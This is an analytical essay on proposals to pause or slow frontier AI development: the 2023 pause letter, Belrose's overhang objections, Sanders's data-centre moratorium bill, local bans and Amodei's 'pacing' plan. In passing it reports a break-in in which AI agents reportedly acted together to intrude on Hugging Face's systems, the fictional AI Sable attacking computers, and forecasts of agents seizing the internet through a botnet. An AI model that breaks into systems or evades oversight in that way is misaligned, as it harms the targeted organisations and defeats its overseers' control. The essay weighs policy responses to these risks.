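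Kraus doubts that the break is so sharp. If ability rises gradually, he argues, each model will resemble the last, and developers can use each generation to help make the next one safe. He suggests that the authors may be assuming a sudden jump like the one between chimpanzees and people, which is far from certain. But gradual progress can still pass a point of no return, and if AI speeds up AI research, new models may arrive faster than anyone can test them.

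The book contains a story about an AI called Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, from the day it finishes training. Its makers do no real safety testing, and when it attacks computer systems, intelligence agencies blame human hackers. Kraus found this carelessness implausible in a world with AI that strong. In November 2026 an AI-aided proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, and no takeover has followed. Real developers also test their models far more than Sable's makers did. But the Hugging Face incident partly resembled the story, because OpenAI missed weeks of warnings and Hugging Face at first did not know who had broken in. Since there were warnings and people were slow to act on them, the incident is a good argument for a rule that forces companies to stop when a test goes badly, and a weaker one for stopping every large training run beforehand.

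### Would a halt stop too much?

Many people who fear superintelligence want to keep other AI. In *Stop!* (Ralston, 2026), Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, begs everyone building frontier models to stop, but he would put resources into specialised systems such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* likewise endorses controllable AI tools and would prohibit only superintelligence.

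Yudkowsky and Soares answer that knowledge from one kind of work carries over to another. Even if nobody built a new language model, people could study the existing ones and find more efficient methods that evade monitoring. This argument is persuasive for research on general-purpose models but much less so for AlphaFold. Yudkowsky conceded this in 2023 when he proposed a tentative exception for biology. He was willing to drop the exception to keep the rule simple, out of concern for enforcement rather than danger.

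The paper also plays down how many people a research ban would affect. It estimates that hundreds or low thousands of people have the skills to improve AI algorithms, compared with tens of millions of software engineers worldwide. It suggests paying AI researchers to work on something else, as the United States did for former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. That might suit a few thousand specialists, but it would make little sense if the ban affected every computer science department.

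### Airstrikes and the charge of extremism

Much of the reaction in 2023 was to a single sentence, in which Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that diplomats should treat preventing extinction by AI as a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* complained that he wanted readers to fear a hypothetical catastrophe more than the nuclear war his plan might start. Mike Solana, who runs the technology newsletter Pirate Wires, responded with the sarcastically titled *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*.

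Yudkowsky replied within two days that he had called for a law and a treaty, and that people who called this "violence" were ignoring the difference between lawful and unlawful force. He said that all law ultimately rests on force and that he had tried to be honest about this. He also denied proposing a nuclear first strike, saying he wanted allied countries to accept the risk that a nuclear power would retaliate if they bombed its data centre with conventional weapons. His account of what he wrote is accurate, but Vice's headline is still a fair, if unfriendly, summary of how he ranked the two dangers.

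On the Effective Altruism Forum, where *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* reproduces Yudkowsky's article, a reader sympathetic to his fears made a better objection. The reader pointed out that countries had limited the spread of nuclear weapons without any treaty to bomb every suspected reactor. Yudkowsky accepted that most agreements bind only the countries that sign them and that attacking a country that had not signed would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He did not expect governments to adopt his plan, and said he expected everyone to die.

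Peter Doocy of Fox News asked about the article at the White House press briefing the day after it appeared, which happens to few opinion pieces. He quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She laughed along with the room and replied, "Your delivery, Peter, it's quite something," according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. A year later, in MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), Yudkowsky's colleagues, who were hardly neutral, judged that the article and a TED talk had had a big impact.

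The 2025 book was deliberately blunt. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that MIRI thought the public was tired of cautious, focus-grouped messages and might respond to a clear one. The approach won praise from people with little else in common, including the television host Whoopi Goldberg, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It also made the authors easy to dismiss. Kraus, who thinks even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high, still found their confidence premature.

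Stop AI faces a different charge, because it breaks the law. It openly favours civil disobedience and hopes to get 3.5% of the population protesting peacefully, a share it takes from research on successful resistance movements. In its proposal, the group promises, "We will never turn violent." In late 2025, according to one of its leaders, a co-founder punched him in a dispute about the organisation and then disappeared. Wikipedia's article *Stop AI* recounts that OpenAI and the police feared violence, and the company's San Francisco offices went into lockdown. The group expelled the co-founder. Politico soon ran a headline about the "unhinged" group at the edge of the AI debate. The episode suggests that recruiting people who believe everyone is about to die carries risks, but it isn't evidence for or against that belief.

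### The position since the book

Public talk of extinction faded after 2023. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a 2026 interview with Soares, starts from the observation that people had begun using AI to plan birthday parties and moved on. Events that summer brought the subject back. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking the book's first anniversary, recounts the Hugging Face break-in and reports that Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held up a copy of the book in Congress in January.

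Support for Yudkowsky and Soares's remedy has grown much less than alarm about the danger. When a former Anthropic researcher warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone by 2030, Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the researcher had not explained what people should do about it. Yudkowsky and Soares do have an answer, and a few people have proposed something similar. In the title of an April post, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2026) asks governments to go as far on chips as Yudkowsky and Soares do in their book.

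Most people who have recently become alarmed ask for less than a halt to all advanced AI development. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks superintelligence may well arrive by early 2028 and calls for "aggressive pacing or a pause" within six to twelve months. That schedule leaves no time to negotiate a worldwide halt. Jurkovic would start by persuading the companies and the state of California. He thinks lobbying in Washington makes sense only after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in.

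Outside these circles, plenty of people still find the premise funny. Wennerberg attended a recent talk by Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the technology industry who regards apocalypse scenarios as science fiction that advertises the companies' products. When Wennerberg asked why activists worried about extinction and protesters against data centres had so little to do with each other, the audience laughed. He partly blames the experts, who either mention human extinction as if it were trivia or bury it under qualifications. He says Stop AI at least makes its point clearly.

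## Pausing frontier training

The best-known request for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March, so the pause would have held the field at roughly its existing level of capability.

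### The 2023 letter

The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key developers. If the developers did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose it. During the pause, the developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, strict enough that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on AI-generated media, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. Developers could keep selling the models they had and training weaker ones.

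Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote its open letter calling for a pause after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed early, and the number of signatures has since reached 31,810. Some early signatures were fake, including those of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute said the letter had leaked before staff were ready to check names.

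OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) covered the letter, and no laboratory announced a pause. In April, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so OpenAI may have complied for a while without agreeing to a pause. Musk announced his AI company, xAI, in July. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run of known size, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 25 times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4.

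### What the time would be for

The signatories wanted a pause because they thought companies were making models more capable faster than anyone was learning to control them, and that no company could slow down alone without losing ground to competitors. The institute suspected that the laboratories would like a pause, and some of their leaders have since said they would support one if others joined. A pause that covers every frontier developer removes the pressure to keep up for as long as the pause lasts.

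Safety researchers could use a pause to study the best existing models before stronger ones replaced them. Regulators could hire staff and write rules, though the institute admitted this would take longer than six months. The public could decide whether it wanted the technology at all. The signatories asked whether people should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", and said that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. Alignment research cannot settle whether to automate those jobs, because an AI that did exactly what its owner wanted could still put people out of work.

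The institute cited recombinant DNA research as a precedent. Biologists halted some gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on safety rules, and then resumed. They were a small, mostly academic community with no product earning billions of dollars. The letter's footnotes give two other examples. In 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but it lifted the halt three years later. Many countries still forbid human cloning.

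### Objections to the letter

Critics called six months arbitrary, and the institute never really explained the number. It said six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but also that the necessary institutions would take longer to build. Its assurance about other countries would not have covered a pause long enough to build those institutions. The institute's better argument was its hope that a short pause would create the political will for slower measures. It noted that UNESCO had already used the letter to press governments on AI ethics.

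The letter also had no condition for ending the pause. The signatories called for "at least" six months but did not say who would decide that training could resume or on what evidence. Meeting the shared safety rules was the obvious condition. But if laboratories had needed to show safety beyond a reasonable doubt before restarting, they might well still be waiting, since nobody knows how to show that for a frontier model. The omission is easy to fix on paper, and later proposals for a pause usually name a condition or a date.

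Nobody could have checked compliance with the letter as written. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, complained that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute replied that the number of operations in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so the pause could apply above some threshold. But OpenAI had refused to publish that number for GPT-4, so outsiders did not know what the threshold was or whether a rival had exceeded it. Legislators can avoid this problem by choosing a figure themselves, as Sanders and Casar did with 10^25 operations in their September 2026 bill.

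Another complaint was that a pause would put the developers who obeyed it at a disadvantage. The blog post *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argued that the GPT-4 threshold was aimed mainly at OpenAI and would give competitors time to improve their own products, and that many signatories worked for such competitors. Musk's founding of xAI a few months later did not dispel this suspicion. The institute replied that only a few developers could train at that level and that nobody wins by building a system they cannot control. That is persuasive if the system really is uncontrollable. But a company does gain by releasing a slightly better product slightly sooner than its rival, and in 2023 most people in the industry thought they were in that situation.

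#### Present harms and doubted dangers

Some of the harshest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Its first reference was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, objected that the letter focused on imagined "powerful digital minds" and ignored harms companies were already causing: exploitation of workers, mass data theft, synthetic media that reinforces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, to answer for what their products generate, and to give affected people, such as artists and gig workers, a say.

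Gebru and colleagues agreed with parts of the letter, including the request for watermarks, and the institute replied that concern about present harms need not compete with concern about future ones. But a pause on training larger models would have left every existing product on the market, so it would have done little for the people Gebru and colleagues had in mind. It is harder to say whether a pause would also have distracted legislators from those people, though at least one bill, Sanders's 2026 data centre bill, covers extinction, jobs and electricity bills together.

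Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, and LeCun both disputed that the danger was close. In an online discussion in April 2023, LeCun said that models like GPT-4 were far from human-level intelligence and that it was premature to design safety measures for a system nobody knew how to build. He wanted governments to regulate products but not research. Ng thought a pause would give up real benefits in areas such as education and health care to guard against remote risks.

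Ng's point about benefits still counts against any pause. LeCun's argument is less convincing now that AI is speeding up AI research. A rule confined to products would also not have covered the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

### Nora Belrose's case against a pause

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum hosted a week-long debate on pausing AI, mostly among people who took the danger from AI seriously. The most discussed contribution was *AI pause will likely backfire* by Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who studied the internal workings of neural networks. She argued that a pause would make catastrophe more likely by weakening safety research, causing a sudden jump in AI ability when it ended, and moving development to places where developers were less careful.

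She thinks safety research depends on trial and error, and that a pause would confine researchers to testing ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models. She cited the years before 2020 as a natural experiment, because researchers then had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study. They theorised instead, and she thinks most of the theory turned out useless or misleading. She also thinks safety work and capability work are almost inseparable. The training method that made language models polite and obedient also made them far more useful, and a ban on capability research might easily stop safety research too.

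The comparison with the years before 2020 is somewhat unfair, because during a pause in 2023 researchers would still have had GPT-4, which nobody had in 2019. The comparison gets weaker with each new generation of models. Researchers limited to the best models of late 2026 would have a great deal to study, and could use those models to work on the problem. Belrose's argument is therefore a better reason to delay a pause than to reject one, though waiting for the most useful moment risks waiting too long.

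Belrose was also optimistic about alignment. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network, which nobody can do with a child's brain. She thought training would almost surely weaken a secret plan to harm people, because such a plan does not help a model earn good ratings. Readers replied that planning and gaining influence do help on many tasks, and that nobody could yet tell a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only where it was trained. Belrose agreed that the outcome depended on how far good behaviour carries over to new situations, and thought the evidence from language models was encouraging. The Hugging Face break-in counts against her view, although it was not a secret plan of the kind she discussed.

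Much of her essay contrasts the pause campaigners would design with the one governments would adopt. She expected researchers who cared least about safety to join laboratories in countries without a pause, illegal projects to rent computers abroad, and companies to exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. She also thought pressure to end the pause would grow as other countries caught up, and that politicians would end it for reasons unrelated to safety.

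In the comments on Belrose's post *AI pause will likely backfire*, one reader answered that the burden of proof shifts once a technology might cause a catastrophe, which most technologies cannot, and that the crux was whether other countries would join. In another exchange, a reader defended a national pause as a stop-gap until there are international rules. Belrose replied that calling it a stop-gap does not bring those rules about, and asked whether a national pause would be worse than no pause if they never came.

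She opposed even a worldwide pause, fearing that the power needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. That fear seems exaggerated, since inspectors already check chemical plants and nuclear sites under treaties without anything like a world government. As she pointed out, though, advanced AI would be far more tempting to keep than chemical weapons. Her doubts about one country pausing alone are harder to answer.

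### How large a jump would follow

Belrose's remaining argument is about overhang, meaning the chips and methods that pile up unused during a halt. This is the most common technical objection to a pause, and simple arithmetic shows that it is partly right and partly wrong.

Suppose every company stops frontier training for exactly a year but goes on buying chips and looking for better methods. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which Epoch last updated in November, the computation in frontier training runs has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Better methods and data also reduce the operations needed to reach a given level of ability. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay that gives only its author's view, is a 10-fold reduction each year. So the first run after the pause could use 5 times as many operations as the last one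 before it, and each operation would achieve 10 times as much:

5 × 10 = 50

The new run would be equivalent to one 50 times as large using the old methods.

The second factor is very uncertain. The essay gives an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold, which puts the jump between 10-fold and 250-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts progress in methods at about 3-fold a year, which gives a 15-fold jump. But that estimate comes from the falling price of running models and may not apply to training.

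Without the pause, however, the companies would have reached the same point on the same day. Suppose the last training run before the pause has a size of 1. With uninterrupted development, a company could start a run of about 7 after six months and 50 after twelve. With the pause, its largest run stays at 1 for the whole year, after which it can start a run of 50. The pause would therefore never allow a larger run than uninterrupted development, unless it led companies to buy more chips or find better methods than they otherwise would have. Belrose gives a reason to expect extra investment from governments that do not pause, but not from companies that do.

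The pause makes the steps between models larger. A company that trains a new model every three months would move up by a factor of about 2.7 each time, and could study each model before starting the next. After a year's pause, it could take all four steps at once. Belrose thinks nearly all the danger of losing control comes from sudden jumps, because people then have no slightly weaker, well-tested AI to help them manage the new one. If she is right, the extra year of safety work has to be worth more than the experience lost.

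The 50-fold figure is probably too high for a pause that companies obeyed. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Training runs have grown faster partly because they have lasted longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense, and companies could not save up training time during a pause. Methods would also improve more slowly, because some of the most valuable changes pay off only in very large runs, which researchers could not do. If chips grow 2.5-fold and methods improve 3-fold, the jump is 7.5-fold.

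Limiting chips or research as well as training makes the jump smaller. The figures below use the higher rates and assume that each limit works perfectly.

| What stops for a year | Growth in computation | Growth from methods | Jump at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 5 | 10 | 50-fold |
| Training and the supply of new chips | 1 | 10 | 10-fold |
| Training and research on methods | 5 | 1 | 5-fold |
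| All of these | 1 | 1 | None |

No real limit would work perfectly. Belrose pointed out that most proposals exempt chip research, because ordinary computers and many industries also need better chips. She calculated that if the chip performance a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause. At the 49% annual growth Epoch AI now reports, it would buy about 54 times as much. These gains matter mainly for long pauses.

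A regulator could also lift a pause in stages, by capping the number of operations in a training run and raising the cap month by month. The cap would not limit how much each operation achieves, however. After a year of research at the 10-fold rate, a run the same size as the last one before the pause would be equivalent to ten of those earlier runs, so the first cap would have to be about a tenth of the old frontier to avoid a jump. Companies would lobby hard against these limits, and Belrose doubted that governments would manage a careful phase-out.

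The wording of the pause also affects the size of the jump when it ends. Under a cap on operations, models keep improving through better methods, so only the extra chips cause a jump. That jump is smaller because the pause restricted less. A pause on ability, like the one in the 2023 letter, would stop models from improving and leave a larger jump. In either case, the overhang is a strong reason to plan how a pause will end, but it does not show that pausing would make AI more powerful than continuing development would.

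### A pause on construction

Sanders introduced his data centre bill in the Senate on 25 March 2026. S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), quotes the 2023 letter at length among its reasons. Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

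Under the bill, an AI data centre is a site, or a group of connected sites under common control, that passes either of two tests. It passes the first if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It passes the second if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid.

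An owner therefore can't avoid the bill by denying that a building is for AI. Twenty megawatts can power about 14,000 modern AI chips, assuming each uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. On the assumptions used earlier for the 100,000-chip machine, they would complete a run of 10^25 operations in about three weeks. This threshold is low enough to cover sites that matter for frontier training, but it would also cover a large liquid-cooled supercomputer used for weather forecasting. The bill has no exemptions, even for hospitals, universities or the government.

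Work on such sites could not "commence or proceed", so construction already under way would have to stop. The Secretary of Energy could demand records and inspect sites, but the bill sets no fine or prison term for building anyway.

#### When construction could resume

Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws that ensure a long list of things:

- The federal government reviews AI products before release and approves only those that are safe and effective.
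- Policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the companies' wealth is shared with the public.
- New data centres do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or worsen climate change.
- Local communities can reject a data centre, which gets no public subsidy and creates union jobs.

Congress would also have to end the halt expressly. Any later Congress could do that by ordinary legislation, whatever the list says, so the list is more an opening demand than a legal test. The list also makes the halt the default, so opponents of AI regulation would have to bargain to restart construction. Several items, such as preventing all job displacement, are more than any law could ensure.

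*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) describes the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", but training would continue on existing chips, and companies could train larger models by using chips that now serve customers. However, a halt on construction would leave less of an overhang than a halt on training. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so most of the computing power that went unbuilt during the halt could not be available as soon as it ended.

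The bill's export rule would add to this effect. The Secretary of Commerce would have to block exports of chips, servers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to be comparable to the whole list above, including the parts about workers and the environment. Few countries, if any, would qualify at first, so close allies would lose access along with rivals. American chip firms would find it hard to sell AI hardware for new sites at home or abroad, so they would probably make less of it, and fewer chips would accumulate.

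#### Reactions to the bill

Industry groups attacked the bill at once. Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition said it "risks rationing access to digital services" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The AI Infrastructure Coalition, co-chaired by former senator Kyrsten Sinema and former congressman Garret Graves, called it a "moratorium on the American economy" (Techstrong IT, *Sanders, AOC Propose National Freeze on Data Center Construction*). McNeill's warning is fair about new capacity, since the bill also covers sites that train no models.

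Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the data centre moratorium, and the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, Daly (2026) reported in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. Their main objection was competition with China. The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, called a halt "a complete capitulation", according to The Washington Times (2026). Democratic senator Mark Warner of Virginia, which has many data centres, called it "idiocy", and Deseret News' *Lawmakers want to ban AI data centers* (2026) found in May that the bill had gained little traction. Another Democratic senator, John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, called it "China First", Fox News' *Fetterman slams AI data center moratorium proposal* reported.

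The sponsors answer this objection with the export rule. It would slow any country that depends on American hardware, but not one that can make enough good chips itself.

Supporters came mostly from outside the AI safety movement. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites the bill as a model and notes that more than 200 environmental groups want a national halt until regulations are in place. The bill also calls for union jobs, prevailing wages and apprenticeships to attract organised labour. But those jobs would come after the halt, and the electricians and pipefitters now working on data centres would lose theirs when it began.

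The White House offered voters something narrower. Daly reported that it got Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and others to promise to build or buy their own power and pay for grid upgrades. If the companies keep this promise, it will address a complaint about electricity bills but do nothing about superintelligence. Many local opponents of data centres would be content with that, but Sanders would not.

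### State and local limits

While Congress did little, states and counties set their own limits. In March, Sanders's office counted more than 100 communities with a halt on new data centres. By October there were over 300, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Interconnected's *Fear of AI bubble could pop the bubble*, which counts only halts still active, gives 183, up from 55 in April. A few places have gone further, including Woodford County, which adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban in September (Urbano, *Data Centers*, 2026). In California, cities and counties passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, halts or bans between June and late October, according to CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026).

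On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state with a statewide limit when Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, ordered a pause on state environmental permits for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reported that the pause would last up to a year. But Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the order has no fixed deadline. The pause ends when a state agency finishes studying data centres' effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Unlike S. 4214, the order exempts sites used mainly for purposes such as manufacturing, medical care and education. Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) found that other governors and legislatures hesitated to copy it.

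Texas, which welcomes data centres more than most states, had its own pause for a few months. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, extended it to environmental permits in September, the latest of several moves before the November election (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). In October the watchdog group Public Citizen accused the state's environmental agency of still issuing permits, which the agency denied (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). By 18 November, two weeks after the election, the agency was reviewing permits again (Scripps News, 2026, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*).

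These limits have barely slowed the growth of computing power. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked each project in areas with a halt, excluding the Texas pause. It found that only about 2.3 of the projects' 21 gigawatts were likely to be delayed, Tom's Hardware reported, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into service in 2027. Most local halts did not cover the project's site, came after the permit was granted, or would expire before construction was due to start.

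A frontier developer that loses one site to a local data center moratorium can train the same model at another. That may not trouble the councils that passed the moratoriums, since a county that wants quiet and cheap water gets both when the developer goes elsewhere. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) advises communities to spend the time gathering data and getting companies to disclose more, which would help them bargain over water and power.

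## Slowing development instead of stopping it

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, and several AI company leaders endorsed it that month. He wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training" and that companies should use the time they gain to make their models safer.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

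Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents and were not much good at deception or hacking. Using them to study the dangers of later AI seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Nora Belrose had made a similar complaint about pausing at GPT-4. Amodei believes the complaint no longer applies, since researchers can now learn a great deal from current models about how alignment works and fails.

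Two developments persuaded him that investing in safety was not enough without also slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which, he writes, OpenAI's agents acted as a "fanatically devoted collective". That exaggerates their unity, since a few agents withdrew, but his argument is about a more capable group with the same faults. He worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast depends on the recent acceleration continuing.

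### The three steps

As a first step, Amodei wants every frontier company to let outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Without them, outsiders could not tell whether a company that had promised to slow down was doing so. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did, and called on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same.

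The next step is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei says some of this would need government support, because the law restricts what competitors can agree on. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone can verify it. He wants the United States to keep its lead over China throughout, which limits how much anyone can slow down.

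Under the plan, governments would make evaluators compulsory, give companies legal room to coordinate, and negotiate abroad. On the day the essay came out, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, also asked for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China, and for a national law that requires testing of frontier models and lets the government block unsafe ones.

Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, but he did not say how much slower development should be. Suppose the critical level is an AI that could take over the internet. If it would otherwise arrive in twelve months, gaining one year would mean halving the rate of progress. If it would arrive in six months, gaining two years would mean cutting progress to a fifth of its present rate. No company has announced a slowdown close to either of these.

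A limit on the rate of progress also requires a way to measure progress, and counting computing operations would miss improvements in methods. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei, in his November sequel, credited OpenAI with a new measure based on perplexity. Perplexity ordinarily measures how badly a model predicts text, so it takes little compute to calculate and changes smoothly. It may be a weaker measure of skills that a model picks up in reinforcement learning, such as hacking.

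### Who agreed, and to what

Sam Altman posted within hours that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Altman, like Amodei, has said pacing does not mean stopping. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right" without committing to anything. Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres.

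Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also publicly agreed by that night, according to the technology writer Michael Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Parekh also lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who agreed. All of them endorsed the general idea of slowing down. Altman's promise about evaluators was more useful because outsiders could later check whether he had kept it.

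### The opposition

President Trump rejected the idea while visiting Ireland. He said it would give China an advantage, and blamed the concern on unnamed "negative forces". On 14 September he called it a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Three days later, Grech (2026) complained in *Dario Is Right* that neither Altman nor Musk had since defended the position they had endorsed.

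The White House soon moved somewhat closer to Amodei's position. It set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators, as Amodei noted in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Neither measure slows AI development, but they show that Trump's first response is a poor guide to his administration's later policy.

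Some of the resistance came from within the industry. Two days before the essay appeared, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips most developers use, had disagreed with calls to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected to companies coordinating. Meta's wealth makes his objection a practical problem for Amodei as well as an argument against him, because companies that slow down together lose ground to any well-funded rival that carries on.

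David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, suspected regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. He challenged Amodei and the others to slow down now, without waiting for government. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing to end open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, says the leading laboratories may be sincere but points out that slower development at the frontier would also suit them strategically.

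These suspicions are reasonable, because the leading company gains if everyone agrees to keep their current positions. But they concern motives, and a rule can be useful even if it benefits the person who proposed it. Amodei's later draft law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would spare most start-ups. It could still create difficulties for a rival that wanted to publish a frontier model's weights. Sacks's challenge was harder to dismiss, because only the fear of losing stops a company from slowing down alone, and Amodei could answer it only by slowing down his own company.

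Karpf approaches the same problem from the left in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He concludes that the industry cannot be trusted to restrain itself. Karpf adds in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. He also thinks the comparison with banking fails, because bank supervisors matter only when a government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by Anthropic has no such power, although a damaging report could embarrass the company or alert a regulator.

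Bernie Sanders objected that a slowdown was too little. He compared it to braking before a cliff, assuming that the driver will go over the edge at any speed. The mathematician Olle Häggström similarly described a car near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, with Amodei proposing to slow from 90 to about 50 kilometres an hour. Slowing down helps a driver who can see far enough ahead to stop in time. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether tests on weaker models would reveal a danger before a stronger model made it irreversible. Amodei hopes they would, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny it.

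### Why an agreement to slow down might be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts are particularly hostile to agreements to produce less, because they harm customers in much the same way as price fixing. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that neither would release a better model before March, subscribers would pay for an inferior product for longer, and neither company would lose them to the other.

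An agreement between AI companies to slow development may violate antitrust law even if the motive is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to make an exception for dangerous goods and services. A company may still slow down by itself, and competitors may generally lobby together for a law that slows them all. The legal risk is greatest when companies coordinate a slowdown themselves, for instance when one chief executive offers to slow down if the others do and the others publicly agree.

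On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers would normally have to prove that the companies actually agreed and that the agreement restrained competition. The companies released new models quickly throughout the autumn, which should help them in court but reflects badly on their promises.

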